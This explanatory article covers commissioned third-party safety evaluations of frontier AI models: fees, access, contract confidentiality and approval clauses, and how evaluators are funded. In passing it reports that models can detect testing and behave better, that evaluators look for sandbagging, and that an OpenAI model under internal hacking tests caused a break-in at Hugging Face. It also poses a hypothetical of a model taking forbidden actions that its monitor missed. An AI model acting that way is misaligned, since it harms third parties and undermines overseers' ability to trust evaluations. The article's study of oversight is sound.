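# Paid third-party safety evaluations of AI: fees, attestations, and their use by insurers and partners

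## What a commissioned safety evaluation is, and who takes part

In a commissioned safety evaluation, an outside organisation (the evaluator) tests an AI system, or reviews the safety practices around it, by agreement with the company that built the system (the developer). The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The word "commissioned" refers to the agreement, whether the evaluator charges a fee, receives free use of the developer's models, or gets only early access.

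The third role is the relying party, someone who took no part in the evaluation but bases a decision on its result. Examples include an insurer pricing cover for a hospital's chatbot and a bank choosing a model for its customer service. Relying parties often see only a few paragraphs about the evaluation in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

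Most tests give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses. Some measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for conduct such as lying or going beyond an assigned task. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that other evaluations look at the company's safety procedures instead of the model.

### Evaluation, audit, certification and attestation

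News reports often use "audit" and "evaluation" interchangeably. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), for example, describes evaluators as professionals "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". This matters because people expect more from an audit than from an evaluation.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. "Verification" means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of computing power used in training. "Assessment" covers both. An "audit" is a systematic examination of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims by a qualified party, done to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation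 meets a standard. By these definitions, spending a week testing a model with biology questions is an evaluation rather than an audit, even if an auditing firm runs the test.

METR, a non-profit that is now one of the most prominent evaluators, made much the same distinction about its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It asked people not to say that it had audited either model. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, and was not formally expected to inform the decision to release. Brundage and colleagues go further, writing that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. However, they also count METR's later review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their proposed assurance levels (grades of how much confidence an audit supports). These two statements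 are somewhat at odds, and the fair reading is probably that there are early examples but no established practice.

Certification adds a decision by a certifying body, which declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Underwriters Laboratories built its business on certifying consumer products. Manufacturers pay for its tests because buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to certify against. An attestation is a signed document in which the evaluator states which system or practice it examined, against which criteria, what it concluded and with what limits. Both evaluations and audits can end in an attestation.

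In a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the developer tests its own model. In a second-party assessment, the tester has an interest in the product as a user, such as a bank trying out a model before buying it. A third party neither makes the product nor depends on it. Real arrangements do not always fit these categories. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, though as direct competitors they were not disinterested outsiders.

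The label "third-party" can also cover work that gives a relying party very little assurance. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's work by re-running its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or supplement the in-house team with expertise and extra staff. A biologist who writes questions for a developer's internal test is supplementing the team, and may teach the developer a great deal without checking its conclusions.

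### One engagement from start to finish

A developer usually asks an evaluator to test a model when it is nearly ready for release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days before the public release.

The two sides then agree on which risks the evaluator will examine, in which version of the model, and for how long, usually in a confidential contract that they negotiate from scratch. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, has disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days to evaluate the Astra model. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its evaluation and ended up with four business days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of an evaluation, states that an independent evaluation often requires 20 business days or more.

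The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. Usually this is "black-box" access through an API, which lets the evaluator's software send inputs and read the model's outputs. A few evaluators also get the model's written reasoning, internal documents, or a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Access to the helpful-only version makes a large difference to what a test can show, because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. A test of the public version therefore measures the refusals as much as the ability, and someone who later finds a way around the refusals can get the answer.

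During testing, the evaluator runs the model through a harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and control software that lets the model attempt a task. Brundage and colleagues report that developers cap the number of requests so tightly that large tests run very slowly, that bugs appear only after hours of running, and that an update to the model during the test period can invalidate the results so far. Realistic tests can also be expensive. One tester quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to find out whether a model could exploit serious unpublished software flaws, and estimated that a single such flaw would cost his team $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market.

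The evaluator may test a different version of the model from the one the public gets. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, where METR's work began. The testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task), and they did not have the released version, which had improvements relevant to the abilities they were testing. OpenAI acknowledged this in its system card and wrote that a reliable judgment would need further experiments on the final version.

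After testing, the developer typically reviews a draft of the report. This review can catch factual mistakes and prevent the release of trade secrets or instructions useful to an attacker, but it also gives the developer a chance to press for other changes. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish.

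The developer then decides whether to release the model, and writes the system card. Some cards name the evaluator and summarise its methods. Others mention outside testing only in general terms; Google DeepMind, for example, often refers to third-party assessors without naming them. Some evaluators publish their full reports on their own websites.

Some evaluators think the sequence starts too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research, told Axios. Events in July 2026 support his view. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, traced a break-in on its systems to an OpenAI model undergoing an internal test of its hacking ability. A check in the two weeks before public launch offers little protection against harm a model does during the developer's own testing.

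### Why the developer's own results are not enough

It would be cheaper for everyone if relying parties could use the developer's own test results. The developer has the best access and usually the most staff. The Frontier Model Forum stresses that outside assessment complements internal work and cannot replace it, which seems right.

A developer that wants to launch on schedule also judges whether its model is safe to launch, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Even if the developer is honest, readers of its published results rarely learn the precise conditions of a test, whether the conclusion holds outside those conditions, or whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Full publication would not solve the problem, because some of the missing details would help attackers and most buyers could not interpret the rest.

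Sachin Panicker, chief AI officer at Fulcrum Digital, which builds products on other companies' models, complained in Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* that the same few vendors often supply the benchmarks, the safety documents and the guardrails. In his view, a business customer's own controls are only as strong as the transparency of the company supplying the model.

Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems, which developers then fixed. A party that relies on an independent evaluator's results instead of the developer's has less reason to worry about motive, but most of the doubts about measurement remain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit working on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to generalise results beyond the specific settings of the test. Models can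 also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. And a test that finds no dangerous behaviour does not establish its absence, because the system may be capable of worse than anything the tester found.

### Who does the evaluating

Non-profits have been the most visible evaluators of frontier models. METR studies how much AI systems can do on their own, Transluce favours methods that examine a model's internals, and SecureBio works on biological risk. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues described as a non-profit in January 2026, concentrates on deception. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are so small that they are at real risk of becoming directly financially dependent on the companies they assess.

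Commercial evaluators are more varied. Irregular tests models' hacking ability and evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI. Vals AI builds benchmarks that measure how models perform at industry-specific tasks, which are less relevant to catastrophic risk than to what many business customers want to know. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is to place embedded evaluators inside Anthropic. These are outsiders who stay for an extended period with access like an employee's. Accenture also has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Conventional security auditors have been around longer than any of these, and leading developers already hire them for SOC 2 reports. These reports cover a company's security and related controls, but give customers little information about whether a model will help someone make a weapon.

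Government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are not part of the paid market, but they influence it. Their tests have been among the few with deeper access, which gives private evaluators a precedent to cite. They can also raise a firm's standing by choosing it as an evaluator. In February 2025 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, chose Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data, as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The two were to develop the tests jointly. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* described a plan in which a developer of any size could test once with Scale and choose whether to share the results with the institutes, and governments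 would not have to pay to build all the testing capacity themselves.

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, estimates that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluation of frontier AI employed only a few hundred people full-time, concentrated in non-profits and government institutes. The UK institute alone reports over 100 technical staff, so developers could commission fewer of these people than the total suggests. For comparison, Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* gives an outside estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at four leading developers, out of more than 11,000 employees. That estimate is based on LinkedIn profiles and similar sources, and three of the four companies said it was too low.

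Evaluators are now raising money quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the ratio between the two figures is not a growth rate. METR had also shared in a large philanthropic commitment in 2024, when the research institute RAND announced about $38 million for a joint project to develop tests and run them on new models before release (RAND, 2024). Vals AI has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. All of these sums are donations or investment, so they don't measure what developers spend on evaluations.

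Demand for third-party safety evaluations rose in 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. It rose again in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. A voluntary White House accord encouraged the same practice, and California passed laws on independent verification. With no federal requirement, organisations that were still very small did much of the work of checking developers.

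### How practice compares with mature auditing

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed how third-party assessment worked at the start of 2026 and compared it with a goal they drew from older fields such as aviation, product testing, computer security and financial auditing. A somewhat condensed version of their comparison follows.

| | Practice in January 2026 | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and uneven; detail depends on the private agreement | Standard public reports, with reasons for any redaction |
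| Access | Mostly that of an ordinary user, with a few deeper pilots | Close to that of a trusted internal engineer |
| Rigour | A fraction of the effort of the best internal teams | At least equal to other safety-critical fields |
| Standards | Early proposals and one-off contracts | Clear professional norms with incentives behind them |
| Monitoring | Snapshots with an unknown shelf life | Continuous checks; confidence falls as the system changes |
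| Scope | Chiefly what the model can do | The whole organisation, including security and governance |
| Participation | Voluntary, by a few developers | All frontier developers |
| Independence | Evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill | Access and finances secure whatever the findings |

The right-hand column describes an ambition that no existing industry fully meets. The United States created an overseer for the auditors of listed companies only after the Enron accounting scandal, and Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest even since that reform. The left-hand column is weaker as evidence where published sources ran out, because the paper then relied on the direct experience of its contributors, who include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, as well as an insurance venture that stands to gain from more auditing. But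 these contributors are also among the few people with inside knowledge of the contracts.

Some of this has changed since January. SecureBio's disclosure about Astra is the kind of reporting the survey found scarce, and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture should provide much deeper access than most evaluators had. The shortage of time has not eased in the same way, and SecureBio had only four days with Astra later in the same year. Brundage and colleagues consider this shortage perhaps the most serious obstacle to rigorous work. They found that test periods rarely exceeded a few weeks and were often only days long, while certification in aviation takes months.

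## How evaluators are paid

Evaluators can get money from the developers whose models they test, from donors, from governments or from investors, and many draw on more than one of these sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards with the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators were few, the same ones appeared across developers, and some had funding from developers they help to evaluate. The mapping relies on disclosures by evaluators and funders, so it omits any fee that neither side discloses.

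In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025), OpenAI wrote that it offers compensation to all of its third-party assessors, and that some decline it "depending on their organizational philosophy". The compensation can be money for the work, help with the cost of using the models, such as API credits, or both. OpenAI added that no payment depends on the results. It did not give amounts or name the assessors who decline.

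The promise not to tie payment to results rules out the crudest source of bias, a bonus for a clean report. It doesn't specify how OpenAI calculates fees, which also matters because each way of charging makes the evaluator depend on something different.

### Fees, retainers and licences

With a fixed project fee, the developer pays a set sum for a defined piece of work, such as a report on a model's hacking ability. Part of the money is often due at the start and the rest on delivery. The evaluator carries the risk of delay. If a late bug or a model update forces it to repeat tests, it must either pay for the extra days itself or test less. The evaluation can therefore be less thorough even if the developer never comments on the conclusions.

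A time-based fee, charged by the day or person-week, moves that risk to the developer. The evaluator earns more from a longer job, so the developer has a reason to cap the hours. Time-based fees are also a poor way to fund an evaluator because test windows are short. SecureBio had only four days with Astra, and a fee for four days would cover little of the much longer job of writing and checking a set of expert questions.

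Evaluators can recover the cost of building tests by licensing them to developers. SecureBio reported in its review of 2025 that it had begun to license its evaluations to several frontier developers, which it saw as a more durable business model. An evaluator that licenses its tests depends on developers continuing to find them useful. When a developer runs a licensed test on its own model, the result is still the developer's own rather than a third party's.

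A retainer is a regular payment, usually monthly or quarterly, that keeps an evaluator available between projects. Retainers suit embedded evaluators, who stay for months. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work, and OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC. With a retainer, the two sides don't have to negotiate again for every model, and the evaluator can keep its staff between launches. But it also concentrates the evaluator's income in one client, which can decline to renew.

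Long engagements can be done without a fee. In March 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR lists this among the work it takes no compensation for.

Finally, a company can buy certification and insurance together from a seller such as the start-up AIUC. The seller has a financial reason to be strict, because it shares in the losses if it covers an unsafe system, but also a reason to be lenient, because it can lose the sale of the policy if it refuses a certificate.

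### What evaluators say they will accept

Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they would in larger and better-established industries. It generally asks clients to pay fair market value, which it considers the right approach until the field is mature enough for other mechanisms. Apollo refuses work if payment depends on the outcome, and it bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

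Apollo also refuses grants and investments, outside its evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this rule, a developer could pay an ordinary fee for a report and reward Apollo later with a donation. The rule probably matters more now than when Apollo wrote it, because Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor (a charity that had housed the project) to become a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose and can have shareholders. Apollo has received donations as well as fees, including a $2,178,700 grant for general support that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended.

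FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research and some consulting, charges for-profit developers because it does not want to subsidise private companies. According to its *We are committed to transparency*, it charges them market rates where practical, and may work free for governments, standards bodies and like-minded non-profits. It limits income from for-profit developers to 10% of its annual revenue and promises to disclose the actual share. The limit also covers charities acting on a developer's behalf.

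SecureBio decides case by case whether to ask a for-profit firm to cover the cost of an assessment or to accept no funding for it. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses in every public report whether the developer paid, which most relying parties cannot learn from a system card, but its policy does not require it to disclose the amount. Because the payments cover the costs of running an assessment, they presumably leave little for building the next test.

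Irregular and Transluce do not appear to have published a policy on payments from developers. Irregular said in a press release that it had raised $80 million, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and had reached millions of dollars in annual revenue, but it did not break the revenue down by customer (Irregular, 2025). Its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Investors who put in that much money expect revenue to grow, and only a handful of companies build frontier models.

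Transluce builds automated tools for examining AI systems. It reports that developers have used its systems in aligning frontier models such as Claude 4. In reporting this, it does not say whether those developers paid.

Some evaluators also have government customers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would develop tests of biological threats for the European Commission's AI Office, as part of a group led by FAR.AI. It described this as its second major government contract for such tests, after one from CAISI. Government contracts make an evaluator less dependent on developers' fees, but they also require it to satisfy a government's priorities and timetable.

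### METR's refusal of payment

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessment work. METR applies this rule to capability evaluations, reviews of developers' own risk reports, and its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Donations fund most of its work, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

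METR accepts model access and free tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tokens are fragments of text, about the length of a short word, that developers use to meter and bill the use of their models. METR describes its free tokens as "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. In a fundraising post, Beth Barnes of METR acknowledged that the organisation is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free model access as an example. She wrote that several developers provided it continuously for research, even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

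Her other example was donations from developers' employees. At the time, METR was open to these if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. It now accepts no donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

METR argues that independent funding has been crucial to choosing the most promising research and keeping its results accurate. However, Barnes wrote that METR has to compete for staff with developers, whose salaries are rising rapidly, and that its fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. Donors can also change their minds or agree with each other too much. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that outside evaluators get their money from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and that this funding is more concentrated than chance would explain.

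In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo on how to divide evaluation work between companies, governments and outsiders, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues give some weight to the argument that developers should bear most of the cost of testing advanced models because they stand to gain the most from them. On this view, a donor who pays for a pre-release evaluation is subsidizing some of the best-funded companies in the world. The researchers treat who should pay and who should evaluate as separate questions, and see a conflict of interest mainly in letting developers do the evaluating.

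Evaluations need some things that donations cannot buy because no outside supplier sells them. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. It also gave METR a guide to setting up the harness, updated answers to a questionnaire about risk, and access to the model's raw written reasoning.

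METR's list of published model evaluations shows a similar pattern. Of 15 reports, 12 involved a partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without permission because their Chinese developers had released them for anyone to download. METR sometimes tests other companies' models independently too, but only after release.

### Published prices

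The payment policies of OpenAI, Apollo Research, SecureBio and FAR.AI contain no price for an evaluation. OpenAI's contracts help explain why, since a clause in the excerpts it published makes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential. An evaluator that signs this needs OpenAI's permission to say what it charged, and two evaluators negotiating with OpenAI at the same time cannot freely compare offers.

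Grants provide a few public figures, but these cover parts of the work or whole organisations. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a $37,000 grant to measure how human experts perform on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The test asks difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and a model's score means little without experts' scores for comparison. OpenAI lists the test among those in its external evaluations. A foundation therefore paid for part of the evidence that helps a developer judge its own model, the kind of subsidy FAR.AI tries to avoid.

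Larger grants pay for new methods. In its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for better capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years. These amounts suggest what a serious programme of test development costs, but a developer commissioning one evaluation would normally pay for only part of that.

### An illustrative budget

Suppose an evaluator assigns four people to a model for six weeks and values their time at $8,000 per person per week. Staff then cost 4 × 6 × $8,000 = $192,000.

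The weekly rate of $8,000 is plausible. Apollo Research's job advertisement, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, offers £100,000 to £200,000 a year (about $135,000 to $270,000), or roughly $2,600 to $5,200 a week. An evaluator's employer must also cover employment taxes, offices, equipment, management and weeks without commissioned work. The rate leaves room for these costs, though less at the top of the pay range.

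Suppose also that the team makes 2,000 test runs and the model costs $4 per million tokens. If each run takes 10 million tokens, it costs $40, and all 2,000 cost $80,000. If each run takes 100 million tokens, the total is $800,000.

| Tokens per run | Staff | Model use | Total | Model use as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $192,000 | $80,000 | $272,000 | 29% |
| 24 million | $192,000 | $192,000 | $384,000 | 50% |
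| 100 million | $192,000 | $800,000 | $992,000 | 81% |

An AI agent working through a long software task can use 100 million tokens, far more than anyone would need to ask a model a set of biology questions, because the harness usually resends the task's history to the model at every step. A run of 1,000 steps averaging 100,000 tokens each uses that many. Developers often charge less for repeated text, which would reduce the bill. But tasks are generally getting longer, because short ones no longer reveal much about the strongest models.

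A fee that covers the staff is worth more than twice as much as free model use in the cheaper case, but less than a quarter as much in the expensive case. An evaluator that refuses a fee but accepts free model use could therefore receive a larger subsidy than a commercial firm that takes $192,000 and pays for its own model use. A relying party that knows only that an evaluator was "unpaid" thus knows fairly little about how much the developer contributed.

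Credits make up a larger share of the cost when the test period is short. The same four people cost only $64,000 over two weeks. If they still complete 2,000 runs of 100 million tokens each, by doing many in parallel, model use accounts for 93% of the total cost.

Giving $800,000 of credits probably also costs the developer less than $800,000, perhaps a good deal less, because the public price of a token normally covers more than the electricity and computer time used to produce it. This makes credits an attractive form of payment for both sides, but the evaluator cannot pay salaries with them or use them to test a competitor's model.

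METR does not publish how many tokens it receives, so outsiders cannot work out their value. METR published six evaluations in partnership with developers in 2025. If each had needed $800,000 of model use, as in the example, the total would have been $4.8 million, or about 35% of the $13.6 million that METR received in contributions in 2024. METR could perhaps afford that now, after its recent fundraising. A newer non-profit with a couple of million dollars a year could not, and would have to accept the credits or run much smaller tests.

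Some outside assessments use less computing. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as it could make them, then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI explained that few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure and expertise for such experiments. A review like this takes mainly staff time, so a fee would matter much more to the assessors than credits would.

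### Why a flat fee can still create dependence

In the example, the evaluator earns $192,000 whatever it finds. If the developer releases four models a year, however, evaluating the next three would bring in another $576,000, and the developer decides who gets that work without having to explain its choice. An evaluator that expects to lose the next contract over a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, even if the developer makes no threat and the current fee is safe.

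Thurnherr and colleagues write that when outside organisations need continuous demand from the companies they evaluate, the need to keep a customer happy could encourage favourable assessments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" These arguments are about incentives, which an evaluator with strong principles may resist. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a report is mild because the model was safe or because the evaluator did not want to upset its client.

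Dropping a respected evaluator shortly after a critical report could also hurt the developer. Journalists and customers would probably notice, and the field is small, so there are few replacements. This risk protects METR more than it protects an unknown firm on its first contract.

FAR.AI's 10% limit deals with the problem more directly. An evaluator with the same rule and annual revenue of $10 million could take at most $1 million from for-profit developers, so losing all of them at once would be a serious but survivable loss. The other $9 million would have to come from elsewhere. An evaluator at the limit that wants to double its work for developers must also double its income from everyone else, so the rule suits a research organisation that does some consulting much better than a company whose main business is testing models. The limit applies to revenue, and FAR.AI's policy does not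 mention free model use.

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs a good relationship with the developer, because its next evaluation requires access. METR took no fee for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment that several developers joined voluntarily, but it needed the companies to take part. It wrote in the report that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected how it designed the exercise. One result was that it offered participants a "silent exit option".

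## What the contract lets an evaluator see and publish

Before testing starts, an evaluator and a developer sign a contract that determines much of how useful the report can be. It sets out what the evaluator will examine, what it can see and for how long, who owns the results, which results are confidential, and whether the developer can delay the report. Few of these contracts are public. OpenAI published excerpts from some of its contracts in 2025, and several of its evaluators described theirs in 2026, so most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI.

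### Scope and access

The scope clause names the model and the questions the evaluator will ask about it. A narrow scope can mislead readers even if every sentence of the report is correct. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, could speed up AI research. METR stated that it had not assessed whether the model keeps to its intended goals and constraints. A customer who heard only that METR had evaluated Opus 5.5 could easily assume that the evaluation covered this too.

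The access clause determines what evidence the evaluator can collect. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that it intends to release, and it gives them more access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation. For GPT-5, several organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which allowed them to look for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Where needed, OpenAI also agreed not to retain the testers' data. This matters because a test loses much of its value if later models are trained on its questions.

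Evaluators who get only release-ready models by default can't test the versions that only the developer's staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes beyond the complaint, described earlier, that tests just before release come too late. It argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as an employee. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

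### OpenAI's contract excerpts

In November 2025, OpenAI published three excerpts, which it called illustrative, from its agreements with outside assessors. One lets the evaluator (the "Supplier") use its work product for research, teaching and academic publication. Work product presumably means whatever the evaluator creates or discovers during the job, from raw scores to the finished report. The use must be non-commercial and must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit it "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

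Under the same clause, either the evaluator keeps this right or OpenAI "licenses back" the right to the evaluator. The second wording suggests that under some contracts OpenAI owns the results and gives the evaluator limited permission to use them. The ban on commercial use means that an evaluator that wanted to sell an insurer a version of its findings would need a separate agreement with OpenAI.

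The next excerpt defines confidential information. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement covers what one company tells another, such as its plans or source code. OpenAI's definition also covers the work product, so the evaluator's own findings are confidential too. An evaluator that discovered a serious danger would normally need OpenAI's permission to warn another developer or a government agency, unless a law required the disclosure or gave the evaluator the right to make it. Another excerpt permits disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

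OpenAI also treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential. A model, version or snapshot counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the day the evaluator proposes to publish. If an evaluator tests an early version in May and OpenAI releases an improved version in June, the May results remain confidential on a plain reading, because the tested version never became public. Results also remain confidential if OpenAI cancels a release because a test went badly.

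The third excerpt is less restrictive, though it uses different terms and seems to come from a different kind of agreement. Confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. A researcher can also publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. Two evaluators of the same model could therefore have quite different rights, depending on which contract they signed.

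OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It gave three examples of reports published after such a review: METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and Apollo Research's on an earlier model, o1. These examples show that OpenAI has approved some publications, but not whether it has refused others. The approval clause also gives OpenAI more power than its explanation suggests, because the excerpt sets no deadline for a response and doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for withholding approval.

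### Correcting, redacting and approving

A developer can correct mistakes in a draft report and keep secrets out of it without needing the right to approve it. The difference between reviewing and approving a report becomes clear when the developer and the evaluator disagree.

| Developer's right | What it can do with a draft | What happens if the evaluator disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| To comment | Point out errors and argue about wording | The evaluator publishes its own text |
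| To redact | Remove confidential details | The evaluator publishes the report with gaps |
| To approve | Accept or refuse publication | The public sees nothing |

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model took forbidden actions in 12 of 200 test runs, and that the developer's monitoring system missed 9 of the 12. A developer with a right to comment might show that one of the 12 actions was allowed. A developer with a right to redact might remove the description of how the monitor works, because an attacker could use it, and leave the numbers. A developer with a right to approve could delay the whole report until it has replaced the model, when few people would still be interested in the findings.

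Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. They would let auditors publish a summarised or redacted version of the report. The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

In practice, a developer's right to redact a report can come close to a right to approve it. A person with knowledge of past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. In the example, the developer might claim that the monitor's failure rate is a secret. How much the developer can remove depends on how the contract defines confidential information. OpenAI's 2025 definition includes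 the evaluator's work product, so a right to redact confidential information under that definition could in theory cover every page.

According to Tom's Guide, METR's agreement on Opus 5.5 let Anthropic review and edit the summary but gave METR approval of the final text, so Anthropic could not publish a summary in METR's name that METR rejected. These terms are nearly the reverse of OpenAI's 2025 clause.

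### How METR and Redwood Research wrote the Hugging Face report

The report by METR and Redwood Research on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of how access and editing work. OpenAI and the investigators planned two days of work at the company, which Reuters reports became six days over three visits. The researchers noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original plan, they would have had to write the report from much less evidence.

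Even six days were too few to read everything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the agents' outputs often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. A longer visit would have let the investigators check more by hand, though probably not the whole record.

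OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by their findings, and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Changes to emphasis and tone do more than correct errors, because a finding in the first paragraph of a summary reaches many more people than the same finding on a later page. METR and Redwood gave part of the reason for such changes when they disclosed that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They felt this pressure because they could not have done the investigation without OpenAI's invitation and wanted other developers to issue such invitations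 in future. It did not come from a fee, since METR took no payment for the work. A contract that guaranteed full editorial control would not remove the pressure. The disclosure lets readers allow for it, but only roughly, because they can't tell which passages it affected.

### What evaluators asked for in September 2026

More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter that sets out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to Reuters, these include independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide reports that the letter also calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

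Requiring that the evaluator control its own findings would rule out an approval clause like the one in OpenAI's excerpts. Requiring broad access addresses a different weakness, because an evaluator that is free to publish everything can still report only what it was able to see. The condition on commercial business covers more than fees, since an evaluator could charge nothing for its assessment and still depend on the developer through a larger deal elsewhere.

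Protection from retaliation is harder to put into a contract. A clause can stop a developer from suing over an honest report or cutting off access partway through the evaluation, but it cannot easily make the developer invite the evaluator back.

AEF-1, the voluntary standard mentioned earlier, is less confrontational. The AI Evaluator Forum published it as a set of minimum operating conditions, and an evaluator can document how the conditions of a particular job compare. For example, readers can compare its figure of 20 business days with the six days that METR and Redwood had on site, or with the six-week engagement that Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document its conditions in the final report. The standard can therefore be useful even if a developer refuses some of the conditions, because readers will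 learn which ones.

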